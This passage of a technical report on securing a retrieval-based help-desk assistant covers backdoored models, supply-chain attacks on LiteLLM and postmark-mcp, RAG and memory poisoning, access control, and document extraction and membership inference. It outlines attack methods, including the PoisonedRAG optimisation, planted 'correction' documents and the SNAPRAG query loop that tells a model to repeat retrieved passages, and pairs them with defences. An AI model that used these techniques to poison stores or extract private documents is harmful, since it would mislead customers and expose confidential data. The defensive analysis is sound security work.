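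A company that runs a model on its own machines can also monitor its internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and an unknown one may look different. Recognising a trigger also doesn't necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language on a trigger and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch.

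A positive result from any of these methods is a good reason to reject a model, but a negative result is weaker evidence that the model is safe, especially if the model is large or the trigger depends on context. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, since a backdoor can do this kind of harm only by eventually producing an action.

### Model files, packages and tool servers

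A model file can run an attacker's code on the company's computers even if the weights contain no backdoor. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a malicious file can run the attacker's program. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout. Some models also come with separate Python files, which need the same scrutiny as any other code.

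The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 came through software rather than a model file. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets one program use models from many suppliers, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), which gives the account of LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever LiteLLM built a new release. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version and ran it in the same environment that held long-lived publishing credentials, so a compromised copy of Trivy could read them.

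On 24 March the attacker used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. In version 1.82.7 the malware ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if the package was installed but never used. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other machines, and sent them to the attacker.

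*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is an account by FutureSearch, the AI company that discovered the attack. Its engineers had not chosen to install the new version, which was installed because a code editor plugin depended on LiteLLM. The malware had a bug: it started a new Python process, which started the malware again, and the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. If the attacker had tested the code properly, the theft might have gone on much longer.

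Accounts of the attack differ on how long the packages were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, but on FutureSearch's timeline the packages had been in quarantine for half an hour by then. The two timelines cannot both be right, and PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it received the reports and imposed the quarantine. The number of victims is uncertain because one automated system may download a package many times.

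The postmark-mcp attack was simpler and came closer to what the help-desk assistant does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides them. In September 2025 someone copied the code of a genuine server for Postmark, an email service, and published it under the same name on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. According to Postmark, which had not published its server on npm, the impostor released 15 working versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The backdoor was ordinary code rather than trained behaviour. Koi, the security company that found it, traces the theft to one added line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

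ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which left two days for the tool to become part of developers' daily work, as Koi describes. Koi admits that its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation, while Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643.

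The help desk's assistant would have requested an email to one customer and received confirmation that it was sent, with no sign of the second recipient. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept sending him emails.

### Seven checks before and during installation

The company can make the first five checks below without running the component, so they belong before the trial.

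| Check | What the company does | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | Follows the link in the supplier's own documentation | Impostors such as postmark-mcp | A genuine supplier that an attacker has compromised |
| 2. Signature or hash | Confirms who released the file and that nobody has changed it since | Files altered or replaced after release | Malicious content that was there at release |
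| 3. File format | Accepts weights only in a format that cannot contain code | Programs that run when a model file opens | A backdoor in the weights |
| 4. Pinned versions | Installs only the exact versions on an approved list | An unexpected new release, such as LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Malware in a version already on the list |
| 5. Component inventory | Lists every model and package, including indirect ones, and compares the list with published warnings | Continued use of components with known problems | Problems that nobody has reported |
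| 6. Isolated trial | Runs the component with fake credentials and records its connections and actions | Malware that acts during the trial | Anything that waits for a condition absent from the trial |
| 7. Staged update | Waits a few days, then moves a small part of the work to the new version | Malware that others find in the meantime, and frequent faults | Rare triggers, and theft from the first machine |

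A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A signature adds evidence of who approved the file. Neither shows that the contents are safe. A hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8 computed on the morning of the attack, for example, would have been accurate even though the file contained malware.

A more useful kind of signature ties a package to the public source code and the system that built it. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's version of this arrangement, Trusted Publishers, would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, because it replaces stored credentials with short-lived ones issued to a particular build process. It would have made the attack harder, but the compromised scanner was already running inside LiteLLM's build system and might have found a way to use the short-lived credentials too. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to run scanning and publishing in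 separate environments, which deals with that problem. The malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM publishes its source code, and this was a warning sign even without signatures. Willison noticed the same mismatch a week later in an attack on Axios, a JavaScript package.

Pinning exact versions would have protected most LiteLLM users. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on the library, and 88% of them allowed one of the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned exact versions. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's version number and hash. The hash matters because someone with stolen credentials can add a new file to an existing release without changing its version number. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected such additions once a release is 14 days old.

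The inventory must include indirect dependencies, because a list of direct ones alone would have missed FutureSearch's copy of LiteLLM. Once a warning appears, software can check the inventory against it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the public record of the LiteLLM attack, lists the two affected versions in a machine-readable format. The credentials may already have been stolen by then, so the company must replace every password and key that the affected machine could reach.

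An isolated trial can expose malicious behavior only if the tester triggers it and looks where it shows. A tester who ran LiteLLM 1.82.7 without loading the proxy server would have found nothing. With postmark-mcp, the tester would have had to inspect everything the tool sent, because the intended recipient's copy of a test email would not show the blind copy.

The waiting period in the last check takes little effort and would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI removed within hours. PyPI suggests three days as an example. Waiting also delays repairs for known flaws, so urgent security updates need an exception. If everyone waited, attacks could take longer to discover, because some are found by their victims, as the LiteLLM attack was. But PyPI also relies on researchers who regularly scan new packages and can find malware without installing it in a working system, though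 they might not have found this attack as quickly.

Suppose that after the wait, the help desk gives a new model 5% of its work, or 100 of its 2,000 actions a day. A fault that affects one action in a thousand has about a 50% chance of appearing within a week (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰), but a backdoor that responds to one message in a million will almost certainly not appear. A limited rollout protects even less against credential theft, because a malicious update can steal credentials from the first machine that runs it. The first machines to run an update should therefore hold as few credentials as possible.

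Several of these checks are impossible if the company rents its language model over the internet, as many do. It never receives the weights, so it cannot hash or scan them or monitor the model's activations. It can ask the supplier for a fixed model version, notice of changes and an account of where the training data came from, but it has to rely on the supplier's word and on limiting what the assistant can do. It can still check the embedding model and packages it installs itself.

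## Controlling what enters the document store

A company installs new models or packages only occasionally, but its document store can change many times a day. At the help desk, customers add to the store whenever they post in the forum or open a ticket, and attackers can use that access to poison the corpus.

### What a planted passage has to do

A planted passage must meet two conditions. The retriever has to return it for the question the attacker has in mind, and the model then has to give the attacker's answer instead of the true one. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses M questions Q₁, …, Q_M, picks a false answer Rᵢ for each, and adds a set of passages Γ to the store D. If E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k passages that the retriever returns from the enlarged store, the attacker wants to maximise

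(1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The term after the sum is 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. For a single passage P aimed at question Q, the two conditions are:

retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

generation: LLM(Q, P) = R

The generation condition tests passage P on its own. This is a simplification, because in practice the model receives P along with other passages that may contradict it.

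The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no false answer, while a persuasive false statement may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, one for each condition. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the first piece was the question. A language model wrote the second piece, a false statement of about 30 words.

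The earlier example with two-number embeddings shows why copying the question works. The customer's question was (4, 3), and the forum post, at (3, 4), came second to the refund policy, with a similarity of 0.96 against 0.97. Suppose the poster adds the likely question to the post, and the new embedding is roughly the sum of the two, (7, 7). The similarity rises to 49 / (5 × 9.90) = 0.99, which puts the post first. Real embedding models do not simply add texts together, but repeating the question has a similar effect.

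A large document store gives little protection against planted passages, because a planted passage competes only with the passages closest to the same question. Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia texts), 99% from HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia texts) and 91% from MS MARCO (8.8 million web texts). With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 94% to 100%.

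The attack is also hard to notice. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the retriever returned a planted passage for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A company that tests its assistant with ordinary questions would probably miss the planted passages, just as it would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Attacks with a single document

With five planted passages and k = 5, the model in those tests often received only the attacker's text. Later studies limit the attacker to one document per question, which is closer to what a single customer could do without attracting attention. The model then usually receives true passages as well, so the planted one has to include a reason to disregard them. Several recent attacks do this by presenting the false answer as a correction.

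CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), labels the true answer as outdated. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues combined these ideas in a story that presents the old answer as once accepted, describes invented events that changed it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree. They tested their attack and the older ones with one document each, on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

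| Attack, one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Questions with a planted document in the top five (MS MARCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% | 88% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% | 83% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% | 77% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% | 66% |

On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG's documents reached the model most often but changed the answer less than half the time. ToxicRAG's documents reached it for only 66% of the questions, but when they did, the model nearly always gave the false answer. A defender can reduce the risk at retrieval or at generation, but a defence that works at one stage may not help at the other.

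The Natural Questions figures overstate the threat because Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 true passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the passages in the store were planted. For MS MARCO they indexed 9,139 true passages, and the planted share was about 1%. The MS MARCO results are therefore the better guide, and there ToxicRAG led the best rival by at most four percentage points. Random variation could easily explain a lead that small, since ToxicRAG's success rate against one of the models on Natural Questions was 88% in one experiment and 71% in a second with apparently identical settings.

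Other studies also show no clear winner among the attacks. The attack in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) outperformed its rivals on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but on MS MARCO it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for CorruptRAG. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested an attack that plants a passage of at most 100 words naming the true answer and denying it. Of the eight models tested, from four vendors, this attack was the most effective on one small model, Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better on some of the others. One planted document is often enough for an attack to succeed, but a company cannot tell from these studies how its own model would respond.

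Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models may resist better because they compare retrieved claims with what they learned in training. This would help with encyclopaedia questions, which most of these tests use, but would help the electronics retailer much less. A model may doubt a passage that names the wrong highest mountain, but it never learned the retailer's return period, and retrieval is meant to supply updates such as a change to that period. The published success rates may therefore understate the danger for private facts.

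### Shifting an opinion

Zou and colleagues chose questions with one correct answer so that they could count successes. A charger manufacturer would instead want the assistant to favour its brand whenever a customer asks for advice, however the request is worded.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate attacks on a known question from attacks that shift a system's stance across many questions the attacker cannot predict. They consider stance attacks harder and more realistic, but find few studies of them and almost no defences. The stance attacks that have been studied include FlippedRAG, which manipulates document rankings to change the balance of opinion in what the model reads, and Topic-FlipRAG, which extends this to a range of related questions.

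Retrieval lets an attacker manipulate the answer with only a few fake reviews. If 10 of 100 reviews are fake, they can move the overall share of favourable reviews by at most about ten points. But the model reads only five passages, and all five can be fake if the attacker words them like customers' questions. Fact-checking helps little, since each fake review may contain only an opinion. The help desk would do better to answer such questions from the average rating given by confirmed buyers, which ordinary code can calculate from all their reviews.

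### Saved memory as a document store

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. An attacker can poison this memory much as a customer can poison the forum, but without any permission to write to it, because the assistant does the writing. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two formulas:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Before each session, a retrieval procedure selects notes from the assistant's memory that seem relevant to the user's request. After the session, an update procedure adds to the memory from the session's full record, which includes everything the assistant read. A false statement in a support ticket can therefore become a note and influence other sessions long after the ticket is closed.

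A poisoned note has to pass one step more than a poisoned document. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the attack into writing, retrieval and use, which gives

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 40% and 80%, the attack succeeds 16% of the time, but a study that reports only the last step would give 80%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns about this problem when discussing an experiment that hid instructions in documents and measured writing and later use separately.

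The same survey describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that succeeded over 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, and MINJA, which only requires the attacker to send the assistant ordinary requests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and found an average success rate of about 50%. Agents that wrote and read memory more readily were easier to poison, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. Many memory systems save only what seems important, which filters out crude attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive that selection. Defences have developed more slowly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) found no earlier work that proposed a defence against poisoning through the output of an agent's tools.

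The help-desk company can limit the damage by giving each customer a separate memory, so that a customer who plants a false note affects only their own later conversations. It should also record where each note came from. A note that a manager approved a refund deserves little trust if its only source is the customer's own message.

### Restricting, delaying and filtering text

The simplest restriction is to search only staff documents when a question concerns refunds or battery safety. Software has to apply this rule before the search, using a record of who wrote each document. An outsider then cannot poison those answers directly, although an insider or someone who has stolen an employee's password still can. The answers also lose knowledge that only customers have, such as a forum post explaining how to revive a particular charger. A less strict rule would allow at most two customer passages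 among the five that the retriever returns.

There is little research on how well source restrictions work. Xu and colleagues find that most defences act on text the retriever has already returned, and that few control what enters the store. Researchers also study attacks more than defences. In the literature that *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys, 28.4% covers data poisoning and 14.9% covers general defence frameworks. The argument for source restrictions therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that a passage cannot change the answer if the retriever cannot return it.

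Quarantine, which keeps new text out of the index for a set time, mostly slows down attackers who learn by trial and error. Without it, a customer who posts a passage, questions the assistant and then revises the post might get through ten versions in an afternoon. If each version has to wait a week, ten versions take ten weeks, and forum readers or moderators have more chances to notice. Quarantine doesn't stop a single well-made document that nobody reads during the wait. It also delays useful posts, including the first reports of a dangerous batch of chargers, so staff need a way to release urgent ones early.

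Several early attacks planted the same claim many times, but removing exact duplicates may not stop such attacks. Zou and colleagues removed texts with identical hashes and found no effect, because a language model had worded each one differently. Software that looks for similar meanings might catch five versions of one claim, but it would miss a single-document attack and flag honest customers who report the same fault. A limit on how many passages from one account can appear in a search is easier to justify, although an attacker can open more accounts.

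The table gives the success rates that Zou and colleagues measured for their own attack, with five planted passages per question. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to use retrieved text and to criticise its own answers, and CRAG uses a separate program to judge the quality of the retrieved text. Both methods were designed to improve answers rather than to provide security.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
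|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Question reworded before the search | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agent that runs its own searches | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The agent did best, perhaps because it searched several times in its own words while the attacker had prepared for the original question. Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted text but makes prompts longer and more expensive. Even with k = 50, where planted text was about a tenth of the model's input, the attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

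Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, did poorly because the planted passages were fluent. A threshold that caught most of them also rejected a large share of genuine text. Even a much better filter would produce mostly false alarms. If 5 of the help desk's 5,000 customer documents are poisoned, a filter that catches 80% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 4 poisoned documents and about 250 genuine ones. If software deletes everything flagged, the company loses about 5% of its genuine customer documents. If a person reviews everything flagged, about 98% of the documents they read will be genuine.

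Prompting the model to be sceptical does not solve the problem either. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, the attack still succeeded between 50% and 75% of the time against InstructRAG, a defence of this kind. The planted passage looks like a reasonable correction, and a model with no other source has little basis for rejecting it.

Even the measured improvements can hide errors that the defences introduced. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. They found that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not given it. For example, a defence that reduces false answers from 40 in 100 to 15 may have prevented 30 and added 5. The usual attack success rate would show only the net reduction of 25.

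The scoring method can also change the ranking of defences. Many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, so they include responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. One response had described the false answer as true only in an alternate universe.

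### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence that works without recognising the poisoned passage. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different passage or small group of passages, and software combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group. "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should count as the same vote, so one version of the method counts keywords that appear in many answers, and another combines the model's predictions token by token.

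On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the method answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, as long as the number of malicious passages stayed within a limit, which was one in ten in most of their tests. The proof does not cover the other 33% of questions that the method answered correctly without an attack, though many of those answers may survive one. In practical tests, the method reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG and planted commands from over 90% to about 10%.

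A simple majority vote can protect the help desk only while most of the retrieved passages are clean. For example, a customer asks how long the company accepts returned chargers. The true answer is 30 days, and an attacker wants the assistant to answer 90. The retriever returns k = 5 passages, and the model answers from each one separately. If two passages are poisoned and the other three agree, the vote is 3 to 2 for 30 days, but a third poisoned passage makes it 3 to 2 for 90 days.

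The middle columns below show what happened when Zou and colleagues gave a model all five passages at once.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, HotpotQA | Attack success, MS MARCO | Majority vote, if every other passage gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% | Correct, 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% | Correct, 3 to 2 |
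| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% | False, 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% | False, 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | False, 5 to 0 |

Voting helps most when one or two passages are poisoned, and with three it is slightly worse than reading everything together. It therefore works best with a rule that limits their number. If the retriever can return at most two passages by customers, an outsider can never outvote three staff documents that agree.

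Often, though, only one of the three staff documents addresses the question, so the three cannot agree on an answer. Suppose the return period appears only in the refund policy. The retriever fills the other two places with the charger manual and the loyalty-point terms, and the model finds no return period in either. Two poisoned passages now win by 2 to 1, even if the store holds forty-five thousand legitimate documents, and a single poisoned passage produces a tie. The store may hold thousands of true facts like this, each stated once. Good documentation makes the problem worse, because careful writers state a rule in only one place to avoid leaving outdated copies.

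Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that useful true passages have to outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person who had only those passages could not tell which answer was right. Requiring at least two matching votes would stop a single poisoned passage, but it would also block every fact that appears in only one passage. If 30% of customers' questions depend on such facts, the assistant would fail to answer those questions even with no attacker present.

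A related problem arises when an answer needs two documents, for example one that classes a charger as an accessory and another that gives the return period for accessories. Larger groups of passages would help, but a poisoned passage would then appear in a larger share of them. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method, samples sets of three from eight retrieved passages. If one of the eight is poisoned, it appears in 38% of the sets on average. If two are poisoned, 64% of the sets contain at least one of them. Another approach keeps all the passages in one prompt and limits which parts of it each token can draw on. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this gave higher accuracy and lower attack success than standard attention.

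When few documents state a fact, the company should rely on an authoritative source rather than on how many documents agree. Software can recognise a question about returns, fetch the current refund policy by its document number, and ignore anything that contradicts it. This protection depends on how well the company secures the policy document.

### Changes that a person should inspect

Nobody can read everything that enters the store. If the help desk receives 200 new customer texts a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours. Most of those texts could do little harm under the limits above, so reviewers should concentrate on changes that would get around those limits.

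| Change to the store | Why it needs a person | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new or edited staff document about money, safety or account access | The assistant treats it as official, so one false edit can be enough | A second employee confirms the change with whoever owns the policy |
| Any text that claims to correct or replace a current rule | Several single-document attacks take this form | Whether the decision it cites really exists |
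| A customer's advice copied into a staff document | It escapes the limits on customer text | Whether the advice is true and safe |
| A new outside source or a bulk import | One approval admits thousands of passages | Who can edit the source, and a random sample of its contents |
| A memory note that other customers' sessions can retrieve | One conversation can affect everyone | Where the claim came from, and whether anyone else needs it |
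| A customer text that changes the answer to a sensitive question | It has met both conditions for a successful attack | Whether the new answer agrees with the official documents |

The inspector has to look beyond the text. A planted correction can be well written and cite plausible authorities, so reading it carefully may only make it more convincing. The inspector can ask the finance department whether it changed the return period, which takes a minute and does not depend on how the passage sounds. Recording who approved each document, and on what evidence, will also help if the company needs to trace a false answer to its source.

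Software can find the texts for the last row. It adds each day's new documents to a trial copy of the index, asks a few hundred sensitive questions, and compares the answers with yesterday's. If 2% of the 200 texts change an answer, a person has four to read, which takes 12 minutes. The test will miss an attack on a question outside the set, so staff should add questions whenever a policy changes or a customer reports a wrong answer. They should also vary the wording, because an attacker may guess customers' phrasing and match it more closely than the test questions do.

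## Preventing leaks from retrieval and from the model

Controlling what enters the document store does not restrict who can read it afterwards. The help desk's store includes customer support tickets with names and addresses, and some staff documents, such as a draft recall notice, are for employees only. The retriever ranks passages only by similarity, so when a customer asks about a late refund, it will rank other customers' complaints about late refunds above almost everything else in the store.

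### Checking permissions before the search

Software can check what a user may read either before or after the search. Suppose a user may read 20% of the documents, and these are scattered randomly among the search results. If the retriever returns five passages and the software then removes the forbidden ones, an average of one passage remains, and in about a third of searches (0.8⁵ = 33%) none does. If the software limits the search to permitted documents first, the retriever can return five passages the user may read.

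Fetching extra passages makes up some of the loss. With 25 candidates, at least five are permitted 58% of the time, and with 50 candidates, 98% of the time. These figures assume that permitted documents are evenly spread, which they rarely are. A customer might be allowed to read only one ticket among thousands of similar ones, and even 50 candidates may not include it. When Arceo and Narsing (2026) filtered after the search in *Securing the Agent*, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no difference between filtering before and after the search, but its filter could choose from 20 candidates and had only eight distracting passages to remove.

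Arceo and Narsing also tested whether retrieval keeps documents secret. They gave three imaginary departments 100 documents each and had users from one department ask 300 questions about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions returned text the user had no right to see. With the check, none did, and each search took about 19 milliseconds longer. Another 90 questions contained injected commands, and these also failed to retrieve forbidden text, because the check depends on who is asking and not on how the question is worded.

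The check has to run on the company's server. It worked equally well in the test when it ran in the user's software, but an attacker who controls that software can skip it.

A filter that runs after the search can also prevent leaks, as Arceo and Narsing's did. But *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences, cites an experiment in which retrieving passages before filtering them exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The two results probably differ in what counts as exposure, since the database has already released the forbidden passage by the time a late filter removes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates such a filter "insufficient alone" because, if it fails, nothing else keeps the passage from the model. Its design instead filters during the search, filters again afterwards, and stores the most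 restricted documents separately.

Both orders rely on accurate labels. When software splits a document, every passage must inherit the document's permissions, and a policy change may require relabelling thousands of them. Having a model infer permissions from the text is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter that scored 0.89 on a measure combining wrongly blocked and wrongly released material, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

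A company can also build a separate index for each role, so that a search never touches a forbidden passage. But a passage shared by several roles then needs a copy in each index, according to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026). If five roles shared all 45,000 staff documents, the company would store 225,000 copies. The help desk could avoid most of this duplication by keeping one index of public manuals and policies and using ordinary code to fetch the logged-in customer's own tickets by account number.

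### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not access control

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that nobody should trust a language model to decide who should receive a document. Some developers do so when they let the retriever return everything and tell the model not to reveal internal documents. The model's decision then depends on the prompt, which the user partly writes, whereas an access rule depends on the user's identity, which software has from the login. The paper's own permission check sits between the assistant and the document store and never reads the request.

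The system should also run the check before it shows the user any list of possible matches, as *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends for agents that query business databases. If a customer types a surname and the assistant asks which of four people they mean, it has already disclosed four customers' names.

A model can leak a document's contents without quoting it. Suppose an internal note allows staff to offer unhappy customers up to 20% off their next order. A customer who asks for 15% and gets it, then asks for 25% and is refused, has learned roughly what the note says. Leaving the note out of the prompt is the only reliable way to prevent answers from revealing its contents.

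### Drawing out stored passages with queries

In document extraction, an attacker uses the assistant's answers to copy the store. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, assume an attacker who can send questions and read answers but has no information about the documents or the models behind the system. The attacker also needs an embedding model, which need not be the one the company uses. The attack then runs in a loop:

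1. The attacker sends a question along with an instruction to repeat the retrieved passages.
2. A program saves any new passages from the answer and discards near-duplicates.
3. The program replaces words in a saved passage until its embedding lies far from the original and from earlier altered versions.
4. The attacker sends the altered text as the next question, which tends to retrieve passages from an unexplored part of the store.

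The researchers tested the attack on five systems, each with 1,000 documents and a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a document as recovered if a score for shared wording exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack recovered 92% of the documents in one system and 97% in another with 1,000 queries, and 69% to 79% in the other three with 2,000 queries. Recovering half of a system's documents took between 208 and 997 queries.

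Coşğun and colleagues then added Llama Guard, a classifier that screened the prompts and the answers. It blocked between 1% and 41% of the queries, depending on the system, but the attack still recovered 51% to 96% of the documents. The models tested were small, and larger ones may refuse more often or comply more often. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced retrieved text more faithfully than two small open models, apparently because the GPT models follow instructions better.

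Qi and colleagues compared six attacks and four defences on four datasets. A classifier that rejects suspicious questions stopped most of the attacks, but it failed against IKEA, which asks natural-sounding questions and never asks for copied text. Telling the model to withhold private material had the same weakness. Asking for a summary reduced copying in every attack. The strongest defence was requiring a minimum similarity between question and passage. At a threshold of 0.5 or more, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing, but the system also failed to retrieve much of what honest users needed.

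Blocking copied text does not stop the facts in it from leaking. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed short sequences matching the source. Models copied long passages in 64% to 89% of cases without the guard and in none with it. But an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt to the replies still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model.

If the system checks permissions before it searches, an attacker using these methods can copy only what their account may already read. At the help desk, that is mostly public manuals and the attacker's own tickets. The problem is harder for a publisher whose subscribers may read its articles but not copy them. Only 16 of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed considered an authorised user as the attacker. An attacker might also use indirect prompt injection to steal data through another user's session.

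### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular document is in the system's document store. Suppose a journalist has what looks like the retailer's draft recall notice for a charger and wants to know whether it is genuine. The journalist already has the text, so the retailer needs to hide whether the notice is in the document store.

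*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a particular document is in an assistant's store. The attacker needs the target document, access to the assistant, a language model and some similar documents that are not in the store. The language model writes about 30 questions, mostly on small details, that only someone with the target document could reliably answer. The attacker asks the assistant these questions and counts the correct answers. The documents outside the store show how many correct answers to expect by chance, and a much higher count suggests that the target is in the store.

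Researchers test such attacks by putting some of a collection's documents in the store and holding back the rest. *E-MIA* (2026), for example, stores 60% of them. Accuracy alone can mislead with this split, since an attacker who always answers "yes" is right 60% of the time. Naseh and colleagues therefore measured how many stored documents an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of the held-back ones. At that error rate, their attack identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks did, at a cost of less than two cents per document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports strong results with five questions.

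The questions used in Naseh's attack are hard to tell from ordinary ones. A classifier built on GPT-4o flagged 63% to 100% of the queries from earlier attacks but only 1.2% of these. A commercial detector flagged 5% of them, a lower rate than the 12.6% it flagged among genuine medical questions. Software that rewords each question before the search weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

The attack works less well when the model can answer the questions from its training, so private documents are the most exposed, much as private facts are the easiest to falsify by poisoning. The help desk can solve the problem by keeping the recall notice out of customers' searches. A hospital assistant that uses many patients' records to answer general questions can't exclude those records, because its answers depend on them, but it still has to keep secret whether any particular patient's record is among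 them.

### What differential privacy promises and costs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a system's output. A randomised system M satisfies it if, for any two document stores X and X′ that differ in one document, and any set of answers S,

P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When δ is 0, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether the document is present can guess correctly with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10. Some of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey use an ε of about 10, which guarantees very little, although real attacks may succeed far less often than the limit allows.

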